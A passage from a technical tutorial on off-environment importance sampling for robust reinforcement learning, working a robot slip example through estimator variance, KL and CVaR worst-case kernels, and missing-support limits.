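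*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper criterion for how fast n must grow, over a sequence of increasingly hard problems, for the estimate to stay accurate. Applied to the average weight, it requires W/n to tend to zero in probability when the runs come from Q, which means that almost every run in the perturbed environment must have a weight that is small compared with n. In the slip example, about 19 per cent of perturbed runs have weights above 100 and 3 per cent have weights above 1,000, so n = 1,000 is well below a comfortable sample size.

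Rare disasters are even harder to estimate by reweighting. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number of runs needed to estimate a rare event's probability to within a small percentage depends on the KL divergence from P to the perturbed distribution conditional on that event. About one perturbed run in a thousand has 20 or more slips. A few tens of thousands of direct runs would measure that probability fairly well, but reweighting would need about 50 million runs from the true environment.

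### Remedies that keep the product of ratios

The following table shows results for several estimators on 1,000 runs of the slip example. A positive bias makes the perturbed environment look safer than it is. The figures for the two self-normalised estimators are large-sample approximations, which are rough when a few runs carry most of the weight.

| Estimator | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
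| Ordinary | 8.1 | 0 |
| Self-normalised | about 3.8 | about +1.6 |
| Per-decision | 1.7 | 0 |
| Self-normalised per-decision | about 0.7 | about +0.3 |
| Ordinary, weights capped at 50 | 1.3 | +2.0 |
| Doubly robust, with an imperfect value model | 0.27 | 0 |
| Per-decision in ten-step windows | 0.25 | 0 in this example |
| Single-step ratio | 0.13 | 0 in this example |
| Direct runs in the perturbed environment | 0.09 | 0 |

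Per-decision weighting cuts the standard error by almost four-fifths without adding bias. But slips near the end are still weighted by nearly the whole product of ratios, so the variance grows at the same exponential rate.

Self-normalisation keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns, so its variance is finite. The estimate is biased towards the return in the true environment, because a small sample has few of the bad runs that should receive most of the weight. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) observe in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* that self-normalised estimators generally cannot avoid exponential dependence on the horizon either.

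Truncation replaces every weight above a cap M with M. Metelli and colleagues bound the resulting bias by B d₂/M, so a higher cap means less bias. They also give a cap that grows with the square root of n. In the slip example with M = 50, the cap affects only runs with 13 or more slips. These runs matter most, so capping their weights raises the expected estimate from −10 to −8.0.

The direction of this bias depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If the analyst counts clean steps instead of slips, capping removes some of the reward, and the expected estimate falls from 40 clean steps to 35.2, which is equivalent to a return of −14.8. An analyst who wants a cautious estimate is therefore better off shifting the returns so that none is negative before capping the weights.

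The analyst can limit the number of ratios in each product by cutting each run into short windows and resetting the weight to 1 at the start of each. This is unbiased in the slip example because a slip has no effect on later steps. In general it can be biased, because each window starts from a state that the true environment produced, and the perturbed environment might have left the agent somewhere worse. Liu and colleagues warn that cutting trajectories short often gives a bias that is hard to control. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, combine short windows with the three remedies above when training robust agents.

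Doubly robust estimation adds an approximate model of the value. Let V̂ₜ(s) be the analyst's guess at the expected discounted reward from step t onwards under Q, starting in state s and with discounting counted from step t. For each run, the analyst subtracts the following quantity from the per-decision estimate:

Σₜ γᵗ wₜ₋₁ · [ρₜ V̂ₜ(sₜ) − Σ_s′ Q(s′ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) V̂ₜ(s′)], for t = 1, …, T.

Each bracket has expectation zero under P, so the correction adds no bias even if V̂ is poor. If V̂ is exact, the estimate is correct on average even if the weights are wrong, which explains the name. In the slip example, an exact V̂ makes every run give −10. The table assumes a V̂ that predicts 0.15 slips for each remaining step instead of 0.2. The long products remain, but they now multiply only the model's error.

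The analyst must be able to average V̂ over next states under Q to use this method, and must still have weights. *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation* (2023) calls the doubly robust version of its approach a meta-estimator, because some other procedure has to supply the weights.

If the analyst can safely run a mild version of the perturbation, mixing in data from it helps a great deal. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 runs come from a slightly damp floor with a slip probability of 0.15. The second moment of the weights from that floor to the wet one is only 2.64. Metelli and colleagues describe a weighting that puts the average of the two sampling probabilities in the denominator. Their bound gives this mixture an effective sample size of at least 500/194 + 500/2.64, or about 192. The drawback is that someone has to run the policy in an altered environment, which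 reweighting was meant to avoid.

### Marginalised weights

The single-step estimator in the table weights each slip by the ratio for that step alone. This is correct here because whether the robot slips now does not depend on earlier slips. The variance of each run's total is 50 times the variance of the product of ρₜ and the slip indicator, or 50 × (0.4 − 0.04) = 18. Averaging over 1,000 runs gives a standard error of √(18/1,000) ≈ 0.13. The variance of the total grows only in proportion to the horizon.

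Liu and colleagues use a similar example for a changed policy. An agent moves around a circle of states, mostly clockwise under one policy and mostly anticlockwise under the other. Both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the ratio for the current action is enough to estimate the average reward. Using the product of all past ratios instead gives weights with exponentially large variance.

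When transitions change the state, the weight must also include the ratio of how often the perturbed and true environments visit that state. Suppose a slip leaves the robot off balance for the next step. A steady robot slips with probability 0.1 in the true environment and 0.2 in the perturbed one, and an off-balance robot slips with probability 0.5 in both. In the long run, the robot is off balance on 1/6 of steps in the true environment and 2/7 in the perturbed one. With only the single-step ratio, the estimated slip rate is 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.25. The correct rate is higher, at 2/7 or about 0.286, because the robot is off balance more often in the perturbed environment.

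Marginalised weights correct this. They multiply each single-step ratio by

m(s) = (share of time in s under Q) / (share of time in s under P),

which is 12/7 for the off-balance state and 6/7 for the steady one. The estimate becomes 6/7 × 5/6 × 0.2 + 12/7 × 1/6 × 0.5 = 2/7, as it should. Ten-step windows would give about 0.281, since this robot soon forgets whether it started off balance. In an environment with lasting damage, the window bias could be much larger.

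Liu and colleagues explain that the three kinds of weight form a sequence. Averaging the trajectory weight over everything that happens after a reward gives the per-decision weight. Averaging the per-decision weight over all histories that could have led to the current state and action gives the marginalised weight. Each step removes noise irrelevant to that reward.

The obstacle is finding m(s). An analyst with complete tables of P and Q could compute it, but could then compute the policy's value directly as well. Liu and colleagues learn it from data instead, using the fact that visits must balance: the long-run share of time in a state equals the rate at which the agent arrives there. Adapted to a changed environment, the condition is

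E_P[m(s) · ρ(s, a, s′) · f(s′)] = E_P[m(s′) · f(s′)] for every function f,

where the expectations are over single transitions in long runs of the true environment. Their algorithm searches for the m that makes the largest violation over a class of test functions f as small as possible. This requires the per-step ratios, but never their product over a trajectory. If the class contains the true value function (and its negative), the largest violation also bounds the bias in the estimated value. If the class is too narrow, or the model for m cannot represent the true ratio, the bias can be substantial and the analyst may not notice.

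Liu and colleagues tested the method on changed policies in a pendulum task, a traffic simulator and a taxi simulation with 2,000 states. In the taxi simulation, it did almost as well as running the target policy. Its accuracy improved as the trajectories grew longer, while that of the importance-sampling estimators got worse. Liu and colleagues also cite proofs that, in the worst case, the mean squared error of any off-policy estimator depends exponentially on the horizon. Marginalised weights exploit structure that many problems have, so their success does not contradict these proofs.

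### Choosing the worst kernel on the same data

The calculations above assume that Q is fixed in advance. If an analyst instead searches the uncertainty set and keeps the lowest reweighted estimate, that minimum is biased downward, as mentioned earlier, even if each estimate is unbiased.

Suppose the adversary can wet the floor during one of ten five-step blocks, raising the slip probability there from 0.1 to 0.2. Every choice has the same true value, −5.5. With single-step ratios, a slip inside the wet block counts twice and every other slip counts once, so the adversary picks whichever block happened to have the most slips in the data. With 100 runs, the average number of slips in a block has a standard error of 0.067, and the highest of ten such averages tends to be about 0.10 above the expected 0.5. The estimated worst case therefore averages about −5.6.

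The bias here is small because single-step ratios are stable and there are only ten candidates. It can be much larger when the weights are long products and the adversary has more freedom. Suppose the adversary can freely set the slip probability at each of the 50 steps, and the batch of 1,000 includes one run with 13 slips. A kernel that makes the robot slip on exactly those 13 steps gives that run a weight of about 5 × 10¹⁴. The kernel's true value is −13, but the ordinary estimate is around minus six trillion. Metelli and colleagues describe the corresponding problem in policy optimisation, where maximising the reweighted estimate favours distributions that concentrate probability on the best outcome in the sample.

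Sample splitting removes the selection bias. The analyst searches for the worst kernel on one half of the trajectories and estimates the policy's value under that kernel on the other half. In the wet-block example, the chosen block has no excess of slips in the second half, so the expected estimate is −5.5. The kernel fitted to a single run almost certainly matches no trajectory in the second half. Its weights are then all zero, which shows that the data cannot be used to evaluate it.

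Splitting leaves fewer runs for each task, although the analyst can swap the halves and average the two estimates. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) similarly splits the data when learning marginalised weights, with a separate ratio for each of several subsets. Chen and colleagues' algorithm for an editable simulator also splits batches to avoid bias. Its variance gradient includes a product of two expectations, and estimating both from the same trajectories would bias the product, so the algorithm estimates each expectation from a different half.

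Even with splitting, the chosen kernel may not be the worst one in the set, and splitting does not reduce the variance of the weights. To address the variance, Metelli and colleagues maximise the estimated return minus a multiple of √(d₂/n), so a distribution far from the data needs a correspondingly higher estimated return to be chosen. An adversary could minimise the estimate plus the same penalty, which would steer it away from kernels whose estimated returns are low only because their weights are noisy.

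## What must be known about the true transition probabilities

Every estimator so far requires the per-step ratio Q(s′ | s, a)/P(s′ | s, a) to be known. In most applications P is unknown, and whether that matters depends on how the analyst defines Q. An analyst who specifies Q as a separate model also needs P to compute the ratio. One who defines Q as a distortion of P may need only samples from P, or only the returns.

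### A separate model of the perturbed environment

Suppose a flooring manufacturer's tests show that the robot slips with probability 0.20 on a wet floor. This gives Q but not P, the dry-floor probabilities, so the analyst must also find P, usually by estimating it from the log. Any error in the estimate affects the ratios, and these errors compound when the ratios are multiplied to get the trajectory weight. If every ratio is 5 per cent too high, a 50-step weight is too high by a factor of 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11. If each ratio were instead 5 per cent too high or too low at random, the errors would partly cancel, and the weight would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4.

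The errors in a fitted P follow neither pattern exactly, because overestimating the probability of one outcome means underestimating another. If the slip probability in the true environment is 0.10 but the analyst estimates it as 0.11, the ratio for a slip falls from 2 to 1.82, while the ratio for a clean step rises from 0.889 to 0.899. The following table shows the values the estimators would converge to with unlimited trajectories but a slightly wrong P. The correct value is −10.

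| Estimator | Slip probability put at 0.09 | Slip probability put at 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −21.4 | −5.8 |
| Per-decision | −15.7 | −7.3 |
| Self-normalised | −11.0 | −9.2 |
| Single-step ratio | −11.1 | −9.1 |

Self-normalisation helps because the error mostly shifts the average weight, from 1 to 1.95 in the first column and to 0.63 in the second. In principle, this shift also makes the error detectable, but with 1,000 runs the average of even exact weights has a standard error of 0.44, so 0.63 would not look suspicious.

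The more P varies, the less precisely the data determine it. If the slip probability is the same everywhere, estimating it from a separate batch of 1,000 runs gives a standard error of about 0.0013. An error of that size in either direction moves the limit of the ordinary estimator to −9.2 or −10.9. If the probability differs among 100 floor tiles that the robot crosses equally often, the standard error for each tile is about 0.013.

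Estimating P from the runs being reweighted can reduce the error, because a batch with too many slips then gives each slip a smaller ratio. With single-step ratios, the extra slips and smaller ratios cancel exactly in the slip example, so every batch containing a slip gives an estimate of −10. The estimate is this precise because Q already contains the answer in this example. More generally, an analyst who can sample from Q could simulate the perturbed environment without needing P. Reweighting is still useful if the policy exists only in the recorded runs, as with a human operator who cannot be put in the simulator.

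Estimating P is much harder when states are continuous or have many dimensions, because the analyst then needs a probability density for every next state. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) notes that robust methods requiring the true transition probabilities are difficult to scale beyond problems small enough for tables. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) describes a related problem with learned simulators. When a model predicts from its own previous predictions, small one-step errors accumulate and the simulated states drift away from reality. Reweighting uses states recorded in the true environment, so accumulated errors affect only the weights.

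### Defining Q relative to P

The analyst can avoid the density of P by specifying how the perturbation distorts it. Let h(s, a, s′) be a positive number that says how strongly the perturbation favours each next state, and define

Q(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · h(s, a, s′) / E_P[h | s, a].

The denominator makes the perturbed probabilities sum to 1. Dividing them by P gives the per-step ratio h(s, a, s′)/E_P[h | s, a], which depends on P only through one average for each state and action. Samples of next states are enough to estimate that average.

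The wet floor example has this form, with h equal to 2.25 for a slip and 1 for a clean step, which multiplies the odds of slipping by 2.25. The average of h is 0.1 × 2.25 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.125, so the ratios are 2.25/1.125 = 2 and 1/1.125 = 8/9, as before. Every 50-step run has the same factor of 1.125⁵⁰ in its denominator. This factor cancels in the self-normalised estimator, so the average isn't needed. The shortcut fails when the average differs between states or actions.

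Defining Q relative to P also changes which environment is evaluated. If the true slip probability turned out to be 0.15, multiplying the odds by 2.25 would give a slip probability of 0.28, whereas the manufacturer's figure would still be 0.20. An analyst who has measured a worse environment cannot avoid needing P by rewriting Q as a multiple of it, because finding the right multiple requires P.

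### The worst kernel under a KL budget

Robust reinforcement learning often needs only a relative definition, since it asks for the worst kernel within some distance of P. With a KL budget, that kernel has an explicit form. Consider one state and action, and write p and q for the true and perturbed distributions of the next state. Let V(s′) be the value of continuing from s′. The adversary chooses q to minimise Σ q(s′) V(s′), subject to

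Σ q(s′) log(q(s′)/p(s′)) ≤ β and Σ q(s′) = 1,

where β is the budget. Introduce a multiplier λ for the budget and κ for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to q(s′) to zero gives

V(s′) + λ (log(q(s′)/p(s′)) + 1) + κ = 0.

Solving for q(s′)/p(s′) shows that the ratio is proportional to exp(−V(s′)/λ). Since the ratio must average 1 under P, the constant follows:

ρ(s′) = exp(−V(s′)/λ) / E_P[exp(−V/λ) | s, a].

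So the adversary makes low-valued next states more likely and high-valued ones less likely. A large λ leaves the kernel almost unchanged, while a λ close to zero moves nearly all the probability to the worst reachable state. If the reward depends on the outcome of the transition, V should include that reward.

Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and let λ = 12.33. The exponentials are 0.444 and 1, and their average is 0.9 × 0.444 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing each exponential by this average gives a ratio of 0.889 for the good state and 2 for the bad one, which raises the probability of the bad state from 0.10 to 0.20. The expected value falls from 9 to 8.

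These are the same ratios as in the slip example, so the KL divergence is again about 0.044. The reward for a slip is always 1 lower than for a clean step, and a slip has no later effect, so λ = 1.233 gives the same kernel there. The wet floor is therefore the worst environment an adversary can create with a KL budget of 0.044 per step.

Wang and colleagues write the ratio as exp(−(V(s′) − ω)/λ), where ω is the value of V(s′) at which the ratio equals 1. They prove that ω lies between the expected next-state values under the worst and true kernels. In the example, ω is 8.55, between expected values of 8 and 9.

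If the analyst has chosen β instead of λ, finding λ is a one-dimensional search. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use the dual form of the problem, which in the present notation is

worst expected value = max over λ of { −λ log E_P[exp(−V/λ)] − λβ }.

At λ = 12.33 the first term is 8.55 and the second subtracts 0.55, giving 8. The expectation is under the true kernel, so the analyst can estimate it by averaging exp(−V/λ) over sampled next states. The analyst cannot use the simpler method of taking the lowest sampled value as the worst case, because it puts all the probability on one of the m samples. Kim and Sreenath point out that this gives a KL divergence of log m, which for 20 samples is 3.0, far above the budget of 0.044.

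The formula requires several next states from the same state and action, though it doesn't require a density. Wang and colleagues name this requirement as a limitation of their method, which generates runs from the estimated worst kernel. A log with continuous states usually has only one next state for each state and action, so the analyst must either reset a simulator to the same state repeatedly or fit a model that predicts the average of exp(−V/λ) from s and a. Predicting one number is easier than estimating a density, but the errors still compound. If the analyst estimates the average in the example above from 20 fresh samples at each step, the estimate is typically off by about 7.5 per cent, and over 50 steps the weights average about 1.3 instead of 1.

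The bad next state is missing from about 12 per cent of such samples, and the estimated worst case is then no worse than the best. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) notes that the KL worst case changes the likelihood of the observations but adds no new ones, and credits the exponential form to Hu and Hong (2013). In a deterministic simulator, every repeat gives the same next state, so every ratio is 1 and a KL adversary has no effect.

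### Finding the value function and the kernel together

The V in the formula is the policy's value under the worst kernel, which the analyst does not yet know. Using the value under P instead can make the adversary shift the transition probabilities in the wrong direction.

Suppose a robot enters corridor A or corridor B with equal probability. B always gives a return of 7. A gives 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so its expected return in the true environment is 8. The adversary has a KL budget of 0.044 at each random transition. In the first round it uses the true values, so it raises the probability of entering B from 0.50 to 0.65. It also raises the probability of failure in A from 0.20 to 0.33, which lowers A's expected return to 6.7. A is now worse than B, so in the second round the adversary makes the robot more likely to enter A instead. After that, the transition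 probabilities stop changing. The robot's overall expected return is 7.5 in the true environment, 6.9 after the first round and 6.8 after the second.

The general procedure repeatedly computes the policy's value under the current kernel, then uses that value in the exponential formula to get the next kernel. Wang and colleagues prove that after n rounds the largest error in the value is at most γⁿ times its initial size. Their proof assumes an exact value function in each round, but large problems require an approximation.

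An error in V does less harm to reweighting than an error in the denominator. With the correct denominator, the formula gives the ratios of a valid transition kernel to the true one, whatever function V is. The reweighted return then estimates the policy's value under that kernel, although if V is poor, the kernel may not be the worst one in the set. If the denominator is wrong, the ratios no longer average 1, and the estimate may not correspond to any environment.

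### Budgets for whole trajectories

An adversary that distorts whole trajectories can require even less information. Suppose it may give each trajectory any weight ξ(τ) between 0 and 1/α, provided that the weights average 1 in the true environment. To make the expected return E_P[ξG] as low as possible, it should put the largest permitted weight on the lowest returns. Giving weight 1/α to the worst fraction α of trajectories uses up the whole average, since α × 1/α = 1, so every other trajectory gets weight 0. Moving weight from a lower return to a higher one could only raise the result. Therefore

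min E_P[ξG] = the mean of the worst fraction α of returns.

The right-hand side is the conditional value at risk of the return, or CVaR, a common risk measure in finance. The left-hand side is its dual form. (If several trajectories tie at the boundary, some get a weight between 0 and 1/α.)

To estimate the worst case, the analyst averages the lowest fraction α of the returns, which is the lowest 50 of 1,000 runs when α = 0.05. In the slip example, this average is about −9.8, with a standard error of about 0.18. The calculation uses no states, actions, transition probabilities or value function. The weights are also stable however long the trajectories are, because their second moment is always 1/α = 20, which gives an effective sample size of 50.

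*Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) states more generally that, for a class of limits on the weights that includes caps and KL budgets, the worst case depends on the data only through the distribution of the outcome being evaluated. With a KL budget on whole trajectories, for example, the worst-case weight is exp(−G/λ) divided by its average. In the slip example, λ = 1.233 reproduces the wet floor's trajectory weights exactly, so the analyst could compute them from the returns. But these weights have no cap and are as unstable as before.

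Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connected the CVaR adversary to changes in the transition kernel. They let the adversary multiply the transition probabilities at each step, provided the product of these factors along any trajectory never exceeds 1/α. They argue that the worst expected return under this constraint is the CVaR. Large factors early in a trajectory lower the limit on later ones, so the adversary cannot make the most damaging change at every step.

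*ACREL* (Godbout, Heuillet and colleagues, 2021) tracks the budget explicitly. The adversary starts with 1/α, and after each transition the remaining budget is divided by the factor for the state that occurred. With a budget of 20, an adversary that doubles the slip probability has 10 left after one slip and 1.25 after four in a row, which is too little to double any probability again. If the first step is instead clean, with a factor of 8/9, the budget rises to 22.5. The adversary has to alter transitions as they happen, so the guarantee assumes access to the true probabilities, which are not needed to average the lowest returns.

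A budget that renews at every step is much more pessimistic than one for the whole trajectory. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives an example with two random steps and four equally likely outcomes, the worst two of which have costs of 2 and 4. With α = 0.5, a budget for the whole trajectory gives the average of the worst half, which is 3. Applying the same α at each step lets the adversary double the probability of the worse transition twice, so the outcome with a cost of 4 becomes certain.

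The gap widens with the horizon. In the slip example with 50-step trajectories, the worst case is −6.7 when each trajectory's weight is capped at 2 and −10 when each per-step ratio is capped at 2. Raising the cap to 20 gives −9.8 for whole trajectories but −50 for single steps, because the per-step cap then lets the adversary make the robot slip at every step. The per-step cap corresponds to the rectangular uncertainty sets described earlier, and evaluating it generally requires a value function and next-state samples.

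CVaR is convenient but harder to interpret, because its weights apply to everything random in a trajectory, including the agent's own choices. In one step of the three-state example, an agent that tosses a fair coin between left and right reaches the good state half the time, so with α = 0.5 the worst half of its returns are all 0. An adversary that can only alter transitions, with each ratio capped at 2, cannot reduce the probability of the good state below 0.3. CVaR is 0 partly because its weights make the agent go right 80 per cent of the time. So for a randomised policy, CVaR can be lower than the worst return that any permitted change in the environment would cause.

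The adversary may also need memory. The proof in Chow and colleagues allows any capped weight on whole trajectories, although in their notation each factor depends only on the previous and next states. Singling out the worst 5 per cent of slip runs requires factors that depend on how many slips have already happened. If the adversary has no memory, CVaR is again only a lower bound on the expected return.

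A CVaR estimate may not cover the environment that the analyst fears. The wet floor lies far outside the set for α = 0.05 because its largest trajectory weight is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Its true value is −10, slightly below the CVaR of −9.8.

Optimising CVaR can still produce a policy that withstands changes the theorem doesn't cover. Chow and colleagues planned routes across a grid with 80 obstacles, then tested them on maps where each obstacle had a 50 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring cell. A planner that minimised the average cost failed on more than 120 of 400 runs, while one that used CVaR with α = 0.11 failed on 5. The CVaR planner's successful routes had a cost about 4 per cent higher. Moving an obstacle creates collisions that were impossible on the original map, which violates the support condition. The test therefore supports cautious planning, but not the use of reweighted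 returns to predict performance on the new maps.

### Disturbances through a known channel

Sometimes the analyst knows how randomness enters the environment but not how the environment responds to it. Let s′ = F(s, a, ε), where ε is a random disturbance and F is the unknown physics. Suppose ε has density g_P in the true environment and g_Q in the perturbed one, while F stays the same. If the log records ε, the probability of a trajectory contains the density of each disturbance, and everything that depends on F cancels. The per-step ratio is then

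ρ = g_Q(ε) / g_P(ε).

Action noise is a natural example. If the noise is additive and the log contains both the intended and the executed action, ε is the difference between them. The analyst can then estimate the effect of a miscalibrated motor without a model of the robot's body. Wind can also serve as ε for a drone, or rainfall for a dam, provided that someone measured it and its true density is known.

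If the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the perturbation shifts its mean to m, the ratio is exp((mε − m²/2)/σ²), and its second moment is exp(m²/σ²) per step. For a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, the second moment of a 50-step weight is about 90. If six motors with independent noise all shift by that amount, the second moment is about 5 × 10¹¹. Knowing the ratios exactly removes the errors from estimating P, but the weights can still vary too much to be useful.

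A mean shift can also be the worst case under a KL budget. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows this for a loss that is linear in normally distributed noise, where the worst distribution keeps the same covariance. With one noise variable, the budget of 0.044 that doubled the slip probability allows a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. The same work describes research in control theory where an adversary changes the noise distribution and incurs a KL penalty for departing from a normal baseline.

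Some of the tests in Wang and colleagues use a channel of this kind. They add normal noise to a simulated walker's actions, with mean zero during training and a shifted mean during testing. Both densities are known, so an analyst who had logged the noise could compute the ratios for the shifted tests. Other tests change the walker's joint damping or thigh length. Those changes alter F but not the noise density, so the noise ratio would be 1 at every step and would not reflect the perturbation.

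If the log omits the noise, the correct transition ratio is the average of g_Q/g_P over all the disturbances that could have led from s and a to s′. Finding that average generally requires F. An exception is noise added directly to the next state of a deterministic simulator, because the analyst can recover ε by running the simulator from s and a and subtracting its output from the recorded next state.

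The weights are most stable when a disturbance occurs once per run instead of once per step. Suppose one run in ten takes place on a wet morning, the log records the weather, and the analyst wants the expected return if half of them did. The weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for every wet run and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for every dry one. Its second moment is 2.8 whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000. Kim and Sreenath similarly weight an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters, favouring those in which the policy does badly. Such reweighting requires the original data to include some of the bad conditions.

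### What each definition requires

The last row of this table covers ratios that an analyst fits to samples from both environments.

| Definition of the perturbed environment | Ratio or weight | What the analyst needs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model of Q | Q/P at each step | Q and P as explicit probabilities | Errors in P multiply along the trajectory |
| Chosen distortion h of P | h/E_P[h] at each step | h and samples of next states | Errors in the average of h multiply |
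| Worst kernel under a KL budget per step | exp(−V/λ)/E_P[exp(−V/λ)] at each step | V, λ and several next states for each state and action | As above; a poor V gives a kernel that is not the worst |
| Weights on whole trajectories of at most 1/α | 1/α for the worst fraction α of returns, 0 for the rest | Returns and α | The weights also alter the agent's luck, and the set may exclude the feared environment |
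| New noise density in a known channel | g_Q/g_P at each step | Recorded noise and both densities | Changes outside the channel go unnoticed |
| Samples from both environments | Fitted estimate of Q/P | Transitions from the perturbed environment | Errors in the fitted ratio multiply |

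## What theory proves cannot be recovered from the data

Every version of the slip example so far has satisfied the support condition. Suppose the wet floor can also short-circuit the robot's motor. At each step in the perturbed environment, the motor fails with probability 0.01, which incurs a penalty of 100 and ends the run. If it doesn't fail, the robot slips with probability 0.2 as before. In the true environment, the motor never fails.

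A perturbed run completes all 50 steps without a motor failure with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. The other 39 per cent or so contain a failure, which data from the true environment can never include. The per-step ratios are now 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 for a slip and 0.99 × 8/9 = 0.88 for a clean step. They average 0.99 instead of 1, so the trajectory weight averages 0.605.

The policy's value in this perturbed environment is about −47.3. Failures account for −39.5 of that and slips for −7.8. With unlimited data, the ordinary estimator would converge to −6.05, because it counts only the slips in runs without a failure. The per-decision estimator would converge to −7.8, because it also counts slips before a failure. Both self-normalised estimators would converge to −10, as if the motor could not fail. Adding a risk of failure with a penalty of 100 therefore raises the ordinary estimator's estimate of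 the policy's value, and none of the four estimates would change if the penalty were a million.

An analyst who knows Q can at least bound the error. If every return must lie between −150 and 0, the missing 39.5 per cent of runs contribute between −59 and 0, so the correct value lies between about −65 and −6. More data from the true environment would not narrow that range.

### When the average weight gives a warning

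An average weight well below 1 is a good sign of missing support if the weights otherwise vary little. If the floor stayed dry and only the motor changed, every run would have a weight of exactly 0.605, so one run would be enough to detect the problem. With a wet floor on five of the 50 steps, the average of 1,000 valid weights has a standard error of about 0.026, so a shortfall of 0.39 is still obvious. With a wet floor throughout, the standard error is 0.44, which is larger than the shortfall, and most batches average below 1 even when the support condition holds.

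Averaging the per-step ratios works much better here. At any state and action, their expected average is 1 minus the probability that the perturbed environment gives to transitions the true one never makes. Over the 50,000 transitions in 1,000 runs, the average has a standard error of 0.0015, so the shortfall of 0.01 is almost seven standard errors. The test is weaker if these missing transitions occur in only a small part of the environment. If the motor could fail on only one of 100 floor tiles, the log would have about 500 transitions from that tile, and the standard error there would be 0.015, which is larger than the shortfall.

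Errors in P can also make support look missing when it isn't, or make missing support harder to detect. In the earlier example, setting the slip probability to 0.11 instead of 0.10 lowered the average weight to 0.63, although no support was missing. Here, where support is missing, setting it to 0.09 would raise the average from 0.605 to 1.18. An analyst who has explicit tables of P and Q should therefore check them for transitions that have positive probability only under Q. No check on the weights can reveal a failure that the analyst left out of Q.

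### Learning about a state that never appears

The motor example is easy to fix. The analyst knows the cost of a failure, and a failure ends the trajectory, so the missing cost can be added by hand. This doesn't work if the unseen transition leads to a state where the agent must keep acting and nobody knows how the environment will respond. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong et al., 2024) proves that even active exploration of the true environment cannot solve this problem.

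In their setting, a learner runs n episodes in the true environment and may change its policy before each one. Its regret is the gap between the highest robust value of any policy and the robust value of the policy it used, summed over the episodes. The uncertainty set limits the total variation distance between Q and P, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. With a limit of δ, the adversary can move up to δ of the probability at each state and action, including to states that P never reaches.

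The example in their proof has three-step episodes and two states, a good one that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad one that gives nothing. In the true environment, the agent starts in the good state and always stays there. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability, say, 0.8, and the other with probability 0.4. Two versions of the environment differ only in which action is better. Both produce identical data because the agent never visits the bad state.

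With δ = 0.1, the adversary sends the agent from good to bad with probability 0.1. If the agent is in the bad state at the second step, the better action gives it a 0.7 chance of a reward at the third step and the worse action gives it a 0.3 chance, after the adversary has subtracted 0.1 from each. Choosing the worse action therefore lowers the robust value by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. A learner that picks each action half the time loses 0.02 per episode in either version, and any other rule loses more in one of them. Even a million episodes would not reduce this loss, because they give the learner no information about the bad state.

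Lu and colleagues build longer problems from this example and show that any algorithm's regret can grow in proportion to δTn, where T is the number of steps in an episode. The average loss per episode then never shrinks.

This problem can occur even when the support condition holds. Lu and colleagues change the example so that the good state leads to the bad one with probability 2⁻ᵀ in the true environment. For T = 50, the agent would make that transition about once in 10¹⁵ steps, and the transition's per-step ratio would be about 10¹⁴. They also report an essential flaw in Dong and colleagues' earlier proof that full support makes efficient learning possible.

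The example is hard because the bad state is difficult to reach. A learner with a generative model, which is a simulator that samples the next state for any chosen state and action, can query the bad state directly. Existing algorithms then solve the example with a moderate number of samples.

### Why a bounded ratio helps

Learning by interaction becomes possible again if no reward is negative and the worst state has a value of zero, such as a state in which a robot is wrecked and earns nothing whatever it does. The adversary then does the most damage by moving probability δ from the most valuable next states to the zero-value state. The learner needs no data on how to act there, because every action has a value of zero.

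The remaining probability adds up to 1 − δ. Dividing it by 1 − δ gives a proper distribution whose ratio to P never exceeds 1/(1 − δ). Lu and colleagues prove that, for values with a minimum of zero,

worst expected value within total variation distance δ = (1 − δ) × worst expected value over all Q with Q/P ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

For example, suppose the next state is worth 10 or 4 with equal probability, and δ = 0.1. The adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from the better state to the wreck, so the expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. On the right-hand side, the probabilities are 0.4/0.9 and 0.5/0.9, so the expected value is 6.67, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 6 again.

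The factor of 1 − δ matters as much as the cap on the ratio. Ratios of up to 1/(1 − δ) can compound over many steps, so some states may be much rarer in the data than in the worst case. But the value of anything after t steps is multiplied by (1 − δ)ᵗ, which cancels the growth in the ratio. With S states and A actions, Lu and colleagues' algorithm comes within ε of the best robust value after a number of episodes proportional to min(T, 1/δ) · T² · S · A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

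They extend the result to discounted rewards with uncertainty sets that cap Q/P directly. In this setting the discount factor γ has to offset the cap, so the proof requires the cap to be at most 1/γ. Tamar, Xu and Mannor's convergence proof had nearly the same requirement.

### How much more often the worst case visits a state

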